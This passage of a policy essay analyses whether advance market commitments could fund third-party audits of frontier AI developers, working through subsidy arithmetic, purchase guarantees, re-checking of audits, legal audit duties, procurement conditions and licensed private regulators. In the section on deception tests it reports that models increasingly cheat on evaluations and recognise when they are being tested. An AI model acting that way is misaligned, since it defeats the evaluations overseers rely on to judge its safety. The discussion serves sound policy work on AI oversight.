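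AI assurance therefore fails this condition when an assessor reports that it found nothing, which is when buyers most need reassurance. It does better when an audit leaves evidence that someone else can inspect. Vaccine sponsors could rely on existing clinical trials and regulators, but a sponsor of AI assurance would have to create an inspector before it could safely pay for many reports.

### Is there anything like a vaccine factory?

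AMCs suit products that cost a lot to develop but little to produce. Much AI assurance is skilled labour that assessors have to repeat for each customer. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process with a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, and tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. Another assessor can copy these materials at almost no cost, but still has to interview the staff and examine each system.

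If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, a $1 million AAL-2 audit pays for just over three years of one person's work. Increasing the industry's output from 20 such audits a year to 40 would require about 67 more specialists. If the industry could not train them quickly, much of the subsidy would go to higher salaries for specialists who were already qualified.

Some tests do require a large investment before the first sale. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

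The cost per customer then depends on how many developers use the test. If EquiStamp spent $2 million on flaws and used the test for six developers, the cost would be about $333,000 each. A single developer would have to pay the full $2 million. A guarantee of six sales could persuade the company to build the test, much as an AMC persuades a vaccine maker to build a factory.

But software makers repair flaws and developers release new models, so EquiStamp might need to buy another set a year later. A vaccine factory, by contrast, can serve millions of children for a decade. Brundage and colleagues hope automation and shared infrastructure will make audits cheaper, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

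The tail price also works less well for audits because each additional audit costs so much. After the top-up ends, a vaccine maker can sell doses cheaply because it has already built its factory. But if $800,000 of a $1 million audit goes on salaries and computing, the assessor will lose money at any price below $800,000, however many audits it has already sold.

In AI assurance, developing expensive tests meets this condition, but most audits do not. A sponsor could share the cost of a test through a grant or a single contract, and would need an AMC only if it wanted several assessors to compete to build the test.

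### What happens with only a handful of customers?

A small group of frontier developers buys most private evaluations of frontier models, which seems to make hold-up possible. An assessor might spend six months learning one developer's systems and building tools for them. The developer could then offer a lower fee for the next audit, knowing that nobody else has a use for those tools.

The assessor has less to lose than a vaccine maker, however, because its staff can take most of their skills elsewhere. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a supplier invests only if a unit is worth at least c + k/β, where β is the supplier's share of the gains. If an audit costs $800,000 to carry out (c) and requires $100,000 in specialised tools (k), it is worth doing if its value is at least $900,000. But an assessor that gets a quarter of the gains will invest only if the audit is worth at least $1.2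 million, a third more. In the earlier vaccine example, the same share raised the threshold from $2 to $5.

This calculation leaves out that Larkfield can also threaten to withdraw access or choose a more agreeable assessor next time. As Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." The assessor may therefore soften its report as well as lower its price.

An assessor would be better protected with several customers, but there may not be enough of them. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If an assessor earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would provide 16.7%. The assessor would need to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere to bring each of them below 10%.

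A government-funded AMC would give assessors a source of income other than the company under audit, which is what Brundage and colleagues want for AAL-3 audits. But a vaccine AMC prevents hold-up because the buyers commit to a price and so give up some of their own bargaining power. A government that made the same promise in AI assurance would bind only itself, and Larkfield could still refuse access or change assessors.

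The customers would also have to keep buying after the fund ran out. Works in Progress recommends AMCs for products that need support only until a long-term market can take over. It acknowledges that Frontier "risks being a bridge to nowhere" unless governments create such a market for carbon removal.

Ordinary businesses might provide part of that market. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that uncertainty about AI's risks discourages companies from using it. They model the value of an investment to a company as E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how much the return could vary and λ is the company's dislike of risk. Suppose a hospital group expects to gain $10 million from using Larkfield's model, with σ at $4 million and λ at 0.5. It would value the project at $8 million. An audit that reduced σ to $2 million would raise that to $9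 million, so the group should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the audit.

However, E normally includes only the hospitals' own gains and losses. It leaves out the loss to a stranger when someone uses the same model to steal their payroll data. Businesses may therefore pay for evidence that a model is reliable, but have much less reason to fund tests for misuse or loss of control. They may not pay for continuous checks either. Pratt reports that customers request monitoring after release less than any other assurance service, although failures by AI agents may go unnoticed without it.

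The small number of customers is a serious problem, but it is only partly the hold-up problem that an AMC solves. A government fund could protect assessors from a sudden fall in income, but it could not stop developers from using their control over access or ensure that anybody would buy audits after the fund ran out.

### Which services are close enough to buy?

AI assurance includes some services that are nearly ready and others that still depend on research, so a single verdict would be misleading. In the language of AMCs, the nearly ready services are close targets and the others are distant ones:

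| Service | How close it is | What the buyer can check | Is an AMC plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audits | Close | Whether the flaws are real and the company repaired them | Yes, if ordinary contracts cannot provide enough capacity |
| Checks that a company follows its own safety policy | Close | Logs, decisions and interview records | Yes, with a minimum standard for the policy |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Partly ready, but needs constant renewal | Successful attacks, but not the absence of an ability | Perhaps, for short periods |
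| Tests for deception or loss of control | Distant | Very little when the result is reassuring | Not yet |

Security audits have the longest record. Companies already hire specialists to break into their networks, and Brundage and colleagues regard this as a more established industry than frontier AI auditing. These specialists would need new skills to detect threats specific to AI, such as corrupted training data. A sponsor that knew which firms could do this should hire them directly. An AMC would make sense if the sponsor wanted many more firms to acquire those skills and could not predict which would succeed.

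An auditor can also check whether Larkfield follows its own policy by comparing the policy with engineering logs and release decisions, and an inspector can later examine the same records. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. However, a subsidy for this service would reward Larkfield for a weak policy that was easy to comply with, unless the sponsor also set a minimum standard.

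Tests for dangerous abilities are an intermediate case. Assessors already sell them, and a successful attack is easy to verify, but the tests soon stop being useful, so a promise to buy a particular test for ten years would be wasteful. A shorter commitment that required assessors to keep replacing their tests might work, although it would start to resemble an ordinary service contract.

Tests for deception are much further from being ready. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are taking one. A sponsor might pay for a test that met every written requirement and later discover that models behaved well because they had recognised the test. A copayment would not screen out such a test, because the buyer could not tell that it was useless.

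An AMC for deception tests would become more plausible if researchers could reliably train models with known hidden faults, because a sponsor could then see which tests found them. Until then, grants are a better choice, because researchers need money to find out what a good test would look like. The best candidate for an AMC today is an AAL-2 audit of a developer's security and compliance with its own policy, in which the auditor has guaranteed access and someone independent inspects the auditor's work.

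## How could a government design a commitment to buy AI assurance?

Nobody seems to have published a full design for such a commitment. The closest is a British think-tank paper that recommends a family of tools to which AMCs belong and lets officials choose between them. The design choices below therefore start from a few short passages and from what earlier AMCs did.

### Existing proposals

In *Assuring growth* (July 2024), Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways asked Britain's new government to put an initial £50 million into pull mechanisms for AI assurance technology, with private donors matching the money. They list AMCs alongside prizes and milestone payments, and cite the pneumococcal scheme as a successful example of joint public and private funding. They want the government to commission a study first to find out which mechanism suits which technology, and do not say that assurance needs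 an AMC. The only mechanism they describe in any detail is a £10 million prize for methods that would let a developer prove something about a model, such as that its training data contains no sensitive information, without revealing the data.

The paper's "assurance technology" also covers much more than assessment, including firewalls for AI systems, tamper-proof enclosures for chips, and watermarks. Companies can develop many of these products once and sell them many times, which makes them better candidates for an AMC than audits are. The paper cites a forecast by the venture capital firm Juniper Ventures that sales in this broad market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double each year, on average, to reach that figure.

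OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) calls for standards for auditing frontier AI and for steps to "catalyze a network of auditors". It also suggests preparing for audits, apparently compulsory, of a narrow set of models that threaten national security, before and after deployment. It does not specify who would pay the auditors. According to Crews's *Welcome to the Machine* (2026), the full policy paper counts "market-shaping tools" as part of the government's existing toolbox. An AMC is only one of many such tools, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so these proposals are weak evidence that OpenAI supports AMCs.

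People looking for ways to spend new donations to AI safety have discussed a version funded by donors instead of the government. The donors would publish a specification for, say, a third-party audit pipeline. Whenever an AI company used a pipeline that met the specification, the donors would top up the price, until a fixed sum ran out.

Crews, who writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach, arguing that grants, partnerships and incentive programmes are selective by nature and end up favouring a handful of dominant firms. An advance market commitment is less exposed to this problem than a grant, because any supplier that meets the specification can claim the money. Large firms may still influence the specification, however, because they can afford to send staff to the meetings where it is written.

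### A worked example

This example design uses round, invented figures. The product is an AAL-2 audit of a developer's security and its compliance with its own safety policy. Such an audit is the most promising candidate for an AMC. An assessor must spend $20 million on secure premises, tools and training before its first sale. Each audit then costs the assessor $1 million and sells for $1.5 million, and the assessor expects to sell 20 over five years.

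It would earn $0.5 million on each audit, or $10 million in all, which is half of what it needs. A government fund therefore adds a top-up of $0.5 million per audit:

20 × (1.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 20

The assessor now recovers its $20 million, and the fund pays out $10 million. Few investors would take such a risk just to break even, so a real sponsor would have to offer more.

The top-up would also have to compensate investors for the time they wait to be repaid. If the assessor sells four audits a year and its investors want a 10% annual return, the top-up has to rise to about $0.82 million and the fund to about $16.4 million. The examples below ignore interest to keep the arithmetic simple.

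Twenty sales is an ambitious target. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord bought one audit a year, assessors would sell 30 audits in five years, and this assessor would have to sell two-thirds of them.

The sponsor also has to prevent developers from capturing the subsidy by paying less for audits. Larkfield knows that its assessor receives $0.5 million from the fund, so it might offer to pay $1 million for an audit instead of $1.5 million. The assessor's total margin would then return to $10 million, the same as without the subsidy, and taxpayers would have given Larkfield a discount it does not need. The vaccine contract capped the price that poor countries paid, but a contract for AI audits would need to set a minimum price for developers.

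### When developers buy nothing

The fund pays a top-up only when a developer buys an audit, so if no developer buys one, the assessor loses its entire $20 million. If the assessor sees a 60% chance of selling all 20 audits and a 40% chance of selling none, its expected sales fall to 12, and the top-up must rise to about $1.17 million per audit to make the investment worthwhile on average. The fund would then pay more than $23 million if all 20 audits sold, and the assessor would still face a 40% chance of losing its $20 million.

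A purchase guarantee deals with this risk more directly. The fund could promise to pay the assessor $1 million, its expected margin including the top-up, for each of the 20 audits that developers failed to order:

| Audits that developers buy | Fund pays with a top-up alone | Assessor's result | Fund pays with a top-up and guarantee | Assessor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 million | Breaks even | $10 million | Breaks even |
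| 10 | $5 million | Loses $10 million | $15 million | Breaks even |
| 0 | $0 | Loses $20 million | $20 million | Breaks even |

In the last row, the government spends $20 million and receives no audits. It could order the audits itself, at $2 million each, but only if it had already secured access to the developers.

Setting the payment is also difficult. At $1 million, the assessor earns as much from an audit it never carries out as from one it does, so it has no reason to look for customers. At $0.8 million, it would lose $4 million if nobody bought, so it has some reason to look for them. But the example assumes the assessor saves the whole $1 million cost of an audit it does not perform. If $800,000 of that is salaries and it keeps its specialists on the payroll, each missing sale leaves it $1.8 million short.

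A legal duty to commission audits would produce the sales without the guarantee, and might also make the top-up unnecessary. Developers that had to buy an audit could pay $2 million instead of $1.5 million, and 20 sales at $2 million would cover the set-up cost without public money.

The subsidy would then need another justification, most plausibly that it gets assessors ready in time. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways pair their £50 million with a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards for AI systems that pose significant risks. They expect compliance to create customers in the long run, much as emissions standards did for climate technology, and they expect pull funding to start investment while demand is still uncertain. Under this plan, a top-up would run for the three years before the standards became mandatory. If the government announced the roadmap and later dropped it, assessors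 would be left with expensive tools and no market.

### Who should be the buyer?

A central government department is the simplest sponsor. It can consider harm to people who never use the model, and a fund of this size would be a very small part of its budget.

Unlike the department, an agency that uses AI can make an audit a condition of the sale. A health service about to sign a large contract with Larkfield could do this, which would solve the access problem at least for that customer. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want assurance standards in public procurement because a failure in a government service could do severe damage. But an agency will mostly want to know whether the model works for its own purposes, and it has no leverage over a developer that sells nothing to the government. It might be sensible for agencies to demand the audits and for a central fund to pay the top-up, so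 that a hospital does not have to pay for tests for cyberattacks from its own budget.

In a federal country, the national government and the states could both buy AI assurance. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews because they have more resources and access to classified systems. OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one set of reviewers rather than fifty, but its point about expertise is fair. That point matters less for an advance market commitment than for direct testing, because a state could pay for an audit without carrying one out.

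Donors can commit money without waiting for a budget, and matching funds would increase what each public pound can buy. But donors are not easy to recruit. Works in Progress reports that the founders of the carbon removal commitment talked to almost 100 companies before its launch, and most were not interested. Each company that joined had an insider who argued for the idea. The article advises finding an anchor buyer early, because others will follow.

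Some of the largest new donors to AI safety may be people who became rich from shares in AI developers. If Anthropic's founders paid for audits of Anthropic, the money would come from outside the company but not from a disinterested source. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers pay into. This raises the same concern, although pooling the money at least separates each developer from its own assessor.

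### What should the fund pay for?

The fund should pay the same amount for a completed audit whether Larkfield passes or fails. If only certificates earned the top-up, an assessor that honestly failed a client would lose $0.5 million.

The contract should also fix some terms for longer than others. An assessor deciding whether to spend $20 million needs to know what the size of the fund, the top-up and the rules will be for five years, but the tests may need rewriting every year. The contract could therefore state the aim, such as finding out whether Larkfield's safeguards run in every version it sells, and leave the methods to an annex that the sponsor revises annually.

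However, the power to revise requirements lets the sponsor reduce the assessor's profit after the assessor has invested. If new requirements raise the cost of an audit from $1 million to $1.2 million and the top-up stays the same, the assessor's total margin falls from $20 million to $16 million, which is too little to recover its investment. The contract could prevent this by raising the top-up in line with the extra cost and keeping audits already under way on the old rules. Having to pay for new requirements would also discourage the sponsor from adding ones that merely sound good.

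Someone also has to write the first version of the standard. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on standards "with or without government support". A sponsor in a hurry might adopt those standards, which would let the companies under audit decide what their auditors look for. The sponsor should at least add its own requirements, as Frontier did with the certifiers' rules for measuring carbon removal.

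Nobody can yet deliver a finished product for the higher levels of auditing, but a sponsor of AI assurance could pay for intermediate results, such as a working method for detecting a model that the developer had not disclosed. Works in Progress describes how Frontier did something similar for carbon removal. Frontier could not wait for carbon removal to become cheap, so it bought expensive early tonnes from companies that might eventually lower the price, which made the scheme resemble a set of milestone contracts. A sponsor of AI assurance would need experts to judge which methods were promising. Frontier employed about sixteen people, seven of them subject specialists, and spent most of its effort on such judgements.

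The article's warning about being too abstract applies fairly strongly to audits. Before settling on a design, Frontier's staff showed potential buyers how a $100 million commitment might play out year by year, and kept in regular contact with about ten buyers and five suppliers. A government could do the same with a handful of assessors and ask each one whether it would hire people on the terms offered. Officials would have to remember that every supplier has an interest in saying the terms aren't quite good enough.

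### Who judges, and who chooses the assessor?

As in the vaccine contract, an independent committee should decide which assessors may take part in the fund and whether each finished audit deserves payment. Its independence would help prevent hold-up and protect these decisions from the government's other interests. For example, a government that is trying to persuade Larkfield to build a data centre may not welcome a harsh report about the company.

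A government testing body such as UK AISI has the technical knowledge, but it tests models itself and needs developers' cooperation to do so. An accreditation service such as UKAS knows how to check organisations for competence and independence, but not how to tell a good test of a frontier model from a poor one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accreditation as one way to support a market in evaluations. Since standards are still underdeveloped, a small committee with staff borrowed from both bodies could begin work sooner than a full accreditation scheme.

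The committee could give applicants a practical test instead of judging them by their paperwork. It might prepare engineering logs that show a safety filter switched off for three customers, hide them among thousands of ordinary records, and see which applicants find them. This works for security and compliance audits, where the examiner can plant a fault and knows the right answer. It would also give a small research group a fair chance against an accounting firm with better marketing.

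If Larkfield chooses its own assessor from the approved list, the assessors will compete to please Larkfield. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest brokering between evaluators and companies. The fund could pay its top-up only if the assessor was assigned this way. Larkfield would need a right to object, because an assessor might work for a competitor or have poor security, but a limit of one or two objections would stop it from rejecting assessors until it got a lenient one.

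The clearinghouse could assign audits by lottery to spread the work among assessors, but careless assessors would then get as many audits as careful ones. It could instead give more audits to assessors whose earlier audits proved sound when checked.

### Paying for careful work

Neither a flat top-up nor a bounty for each defect reliably rewards thoroughness, so the fund could withhold part of the payment until a second team has repeated some of the work. The amount withheld has to be larger than one might expect.

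Suppose a careless audit costs the assessor $0.4 million instead of $1 million, saving it $0.6 million. The fund re-checks one audit in five, and the second team always notices careless work. If a failed re-check costs the assessor only the $0.5 million top-up on that audit, its expected loss from carelessness is $0.1 million, far less than the saving. Careful work becomes the better choice only when a failed re-check would cost the assessor more than $3 million. The fund could hold back the $4 million in top-ups on the last eight audits and cancel all of them after a serious failure.

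Under this arrangement, an assessor doing four audits a year would wait two years for its first top-up, while it was still trying to recover its set-up costs. A new non-profit might not survive that long. The fund could shorten the wait by re-checking every audit in an assessor's first year and fewer later, once the assessor also had a reputation to lose. Re-checking four of the 20 audits at $1 million each would add $4 million to the cost of the scheme. That is a large addition to a $10 million fund, but without re-checks the sponsor would know little about the quality of the audits it had paid for.

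The government could supplement the top-up with a bonus for each serious defect that the second team confirms. This would give an assessor a reason to keep looking after meeting the minimum requirements. The bonus has to be small enough that an assessor can still earn a living assessing safe models.

### One assessor or several?

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways admit that pull funding cannot guarantee money for small firms, because it goes to whoever delivers. They expect start-ups to compete harder than large companies, which have safer ways to make money. That may be right for inventing new tools, but in auditing, a large firm with existing clients and secure offices may make its first sale much sooner and could take the whole fund before others are ready.

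The sponsor could prevent this by capping each assessor's share, but in a small market every extra assessor is expensive. If two firms each spend $20 million and divide the 20 sales between them, together they need $40 million, of which ordinary sales provide only $10 million. The fund has to supply the other $30 million. In general, for N assessors the fund must pay:

20N − 10 million dollars

One assessor costs the fund $10 million, two cost $30 million in total and three cost $50 million in total. The British paper's £50 million, about $67 million at the paper's exchange rate, would therefore support three assessors if the government spent it on nothing else.

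Competition may still be worth paying for, because with only one assessor, nobody else can repeat its work and developers have no alternative if it fails or loses its independence. A sponsor could reduce the cost by paying once for what every assessor needs, such as a secure facility. If these shared items made up $10 million of each assessor's set-up cost, two assessors would need $30 million in total instead of $40 million, and the fund's share would fall from $30 million to $20 million.

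Grants could also help smaller organisations to enter. In the one-assessor example, a $5 million grant towards set-up costs would allow the government to cut the top-up from $0.5 million to $0.25 million, and the total cost would remain $10 million. The government would lose the $5 million if the assessor never delivered an audit, but it could attract non-profits that have no investors to fund their first two years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recommend £10 million of seed grants and free public computing alongside their pull funding.

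Governments may also want to reserve the money for domestic firms. Britain's order for AI chips was partly an attempt to keep chip companies from moving to America, according to *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026). Few organisations can test frontier models, so excluding foreign firms would leave very little competition. A government might reasonably require domestic firms only for work that involves state secrets.

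### Ending the subsidy

After 20 audits, the assessor in the example has recovered its $20 million and can continue without help, earning $0.5 million on each sale, as long as its tools last. If it had to spend $4 million a year on new tests because the models keep changing, it would need eight sales a year at $1.5 million each to pay for them. That is more than the six signatories would buy from all assessors together. At four sales a year, the price would have to rise to $2 million.

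So the subsidy should get developers used to paying the full price before it ends. The fund might pay a top-up of $0.8 million per sale in the first year and reduce it by $0.15 million each year, to $0.2 million in the fifth. The minimum price for developers would rise as the top-up fell. With four sales a year, this costs the same $10 million. It also gets money to the assessor early, unless the fund holds back too much of it for re-checks.

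Crews doubts that government support ever really phases out. He is writing about social programmes, but assessors and developers would also have reason to lobby for an extension, assessors for the income and developers for cheaper audits. The sponsor could end the commitment when a fixed sum runs out instead of on a set date, as the vaccine scheme's sponsors did with their $1.5 billion. An extension would then require a new decision to spend, which opponents could vote against.

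### What makes the promise binding?

A minister can announce a commitment quickly, but a bank will want to see a contract. Britain's chip companies waited about a year after the announcement for contracts, and by then a different department was in charge. They got their orders, but for most of that year, a chip maker that hired engineers because of the announcement was taking a risk.

The government also needs money to back its commitment. American agencies generally cannot promise funds that Congress has not appropriated, and Congress usually votes funds for a year at a time. A five-year commitment that relied on annual votes would have secure funding only for the first year. Congress can instead provide the whole sum at the start and let it remain available for years. It did so in 2004 for Project BioShield, which reserved $5.6 billion over ten years for buying medical defences against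 biological and other attacks. Later Congresses moved part of that money to other purposes, so even an advance appropriation is not completely safe.

An assurance fund of $10 million, or even $50 million, would be small enough for the government to pay in full on the first day. It could give the money to an independent trustee, much as the vaccine donors relied on the World Bank. Frontier uses a looser model with no money in escrow, according to Works in Progress. Each buyer agrees to a total and an annual schedule of how much Frontier may commit, then signs identical contracts directly with the suppliers. An annual schedule suits government budgeting, but the supplier depends on the buyer's good faith until the buyer signs the individual contracts.

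How a government classifies the spending may also affect how it can pay. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways note that research and development counts as investment under the spending rules of most British political parties, so a government could borrow to pay for it. That would suit a fund for inventing new tests. A yearly audit looks more like an ordinary service, so a finance ministry might insist on paying for it from day-to-day spending, where it would compete for money with nurses' and teachers' salaries.

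No British Parliament can bind the next one, and a new American president can drop a predecessor's programmes. Suppliers know this and will charge for the risk. If the assessor thought there was a 30% chance that a new government would stop the top-ups after ten audits, the break-even top-up would rise from $0.5 million to about $0.59 million. If the fund survived, it would cost about $1.8 million more.

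A multi-year contract can remove much of that risk, because a government that breaks one normally has to pay compensation. American law lets agencies sign contracts for up to five years, with a cancellation payment if Congress stops the funding. In the example, the contract could make all remaining top-ups due immediately if the government cancelled. After five audits, the government would have $7.5 million left to pay whether it cancelled or continued, so a new minister would save nothing by cancelling.

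Political support is harder to write into a contract. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects its chip contracts to create 450 jobs, and a minister who cancelled them would face complaints. Four audits a year would employ about 13 specialists, at the earlier estimate of $300,000 per specialist. Most of the people an audit protects will never know it took place, so few would object if the audits were cancelled.

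A hostile government could undermine the commitment without cancelling it, by paying every invoice but no longer pressing developers to admit the auditors. Sales would stop, and under a top-up alone the fund would then owe nothing. With the guarantee, the same neglect would cost the government $20 million instead of $10 million, which gives even a reluctant minister a reason to keep the auditors' access open.

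## Would legal duties, insurance or a pooled fund work better?

An AMC can make audits more profitable, but it can't force developers to buy them or give auditors access, as a law can. Purchasing rules, licences, protection from lawsuits, insurance and shared funds can also create paying customers, usually at less cost to taxpayers than an AMC, but most of them leave developers free to look for the most lenient assessor.

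### A legal duty to be audited

A law that requires an annual audit creates demand as soon as it takes effect, and it can also specify what access the auditor gets. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Lori Trahan has since revised, would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Larkfield would risk up to $365 million by going a year without an auditor, so it would readily pay a $1 million fee.

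People who work in assurance favour legislation. Pratt reports that 46% of 76 respondents at the Glasgow workshop chose it as one of the most promising ways to raise demand, ahead of insurance and legal protection. Many of the respondents would presumably profit from legislation, because they would sell the audits it required.

But a duty to obtain a report gives Larkfield no reason to want a good one. Suppose one assessor charges $1 million for a thorough audit, another charges $300,000 for a quick one, and both audits satisfy the law. Larkfield saves $700,000 with the quick audit and will probably receive less bad news. The bill would stop developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result and would bar developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, but developers would still choose their auditors. An AMC's top-up rewards quick work too, but a sponsor can refuse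 to pay until a second team has checked the audit. A legislature could require the same checks, though it would need someone to carry them out.

A legal duty can also take effect before there are enough assessors. Suppose that ten developers each need an AAL-2 audit, which takes a little over three years of specialist labour, and that the industry has only 20 specialists. They can do six careful audits a year. Higher fees will not increase that number until more specialists have been trained. In the meantime, either four developers break the law or the 20 specialists audit all ten by spending two years of labour on each instead of three. A shortage therefore rewards the least careful assessors, because they can take on the most clients.

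Lawmakers have tried several ways around this. The bill's annual audit would start a year after enactment, whether or not enough auditors existed. The bill would require the very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier as well. That duty would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for a client. Companies would not have to hire a verifier that did not exist, but a single licensed firm could trigger the duty for all of them and then charge almost whatever it liked. The bill also asks Congress's audit office to report each year on how many verifiers there are and what keeps others out.

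Another solution is to excuse the developer, as the European code does when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes something similar for government testing. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its comments on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. A government that wants to avoid both rushed audits and suspended duties has to pay for capacity beforehand, which is the strongest argument for an AMC alongside a law.

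### Evaluation as a condition of government contracts

A government that buys AI can refuse models that nobody has evaluated. OpenAI recommends that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work.

Requiring an evaluation as a condition of federal sales costs the government little because the seller arranges it. The seller may recover some of the fee through its prices, but the government needs no new fund and may not need a new law. Larkfield would compare the fee with its profit from federal sales. If it sold $50 million a year to agencies at a 30% margin, it would earn $15 million and would readily pay $1 million for an evaluation. A smaller company with $2 million of federal sales at the same margin would earn $600,000,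 less than the fee, and might stop selling to the government. A developer with no interest in federal business could ignore the condition, even if its model were very dangerous.

The condition can also affect companies that are not federal contractors, as procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman explains in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). A company may sell an agency software built on Larkfield's model. If the company falsely certifies that it meets the agency's requirements, it can face penalties for defrauding the government. It therefore has good reason to write the same requirements into its contract with Larkfield, even if Larkfield has never dealt with the agency.

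Agencies could also start by giving evaluated products a better score when comparing bids, and exclude unevaluated ones only later. Tillipman cites FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, as a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a requirement in practice for selling them cloud services, and was later written into law by Congress. She also cites the requirement that agencies buy technology that disabled people can use. Other large customers began to ask for the same accessibility documentation, and many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.

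A purchasing condition may still produce no work for private assessors. If the recognised evaluation is a free CAISI test, Larkfield has no reason to pay anyone else. The public may also learn little. According to Tillipman, the June executive order let the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered". She would prefer that CAISI publish a common method and that accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, with the classified details in a separate annex.

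The government can also easily use its purchasing power for purposes unrelated to evaluation. In 2026, a contract dispute between the government and Anthropic led to an order that agencies stop using the company's technology. A court temporarily blocked the order. A developer that has lost its federal customers for political reasons gains nothing by meeting the evaluation condition, so an assessor that depended on that condition would lose a client. Under an AMC with a purchase guarantee, the assessor would still receive some payment.

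### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private organisations a larger role than auditing, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such organisations would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept.

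Under their proposal, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then develop ways of achieving that result and apply for a licence. One might analyse driving data for signs of danger, and another might require changes to the cars' software. Every car company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

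Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency while all meeting the level of safety their licences require. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents can win customers and earn back its research costs. An AMC is also meant to reward invention, but its sponsors have to specify the product they will buy. With licensed private regulators, the government specifies only the result, which should be easier when methods change every few months.

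The approach depends on being able to observe the results, and car accidents are common enough to count. The U.S. House bill to license independent verification organisations concerns much rarer incidents, those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose five developers each have a 2% annual chance of such an incident under a careless verifier and 1% under a careful one. The government should expect one incident every ten years with the careless verifier and one every twenty with the careful one, so it would need many decades of data to tell them apart.

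Hadfield and Clark partly anticipate this. In their example about biological weapons, a group of experts would judge whether a company's tests justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not misuse a model. That is sensible, but the experts would be judging the verifier's methods rather than its results, and they would need much of the knowledge that governments are said to lack. The bill relies on similar judgements. Each applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods, and a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the developer had ignored its warning. That exception is good because it gives verifiers a strong reason to warn developers in writing.

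The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That would greatly reduce the government's work in overseeing AI in hospitals or banks. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and suggests that the government might assess them faster and more independently itself. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies would be too few to sustain competing regulators. They hope that regulators could work under licences from many countries, but this would not add many frontier developers to the market.

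They also warn against neglecting the overseers, and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had legal protection from the consequences of their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the work it had delegated. The bill would put verifiers under supervision, but it would also protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, because a small non-profit could not risk having to pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But a merely careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

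### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

A state can offer developers legal protection for buying verification instead of compelling them to buy it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which companies earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom is a donor-funded non-profit that campaigns for verification laws. It backed an early version of California's SB 813, under which a company would have met a higher standard of care in exchange for some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury said certified developers would have gained an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

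The reward could be worth more than the audit costs. Suppose Larkfield faces a 1% chance each year of causing harm that leads to a $2 billion judgment, an expected cost of $20 million a year. A certificate that halved its chance of losing the case would be worth $10 million a year, so Larkfield would not need a subsidy to buy a $1 million audit. The government would spend nothing, but injured people would receive less compensation.

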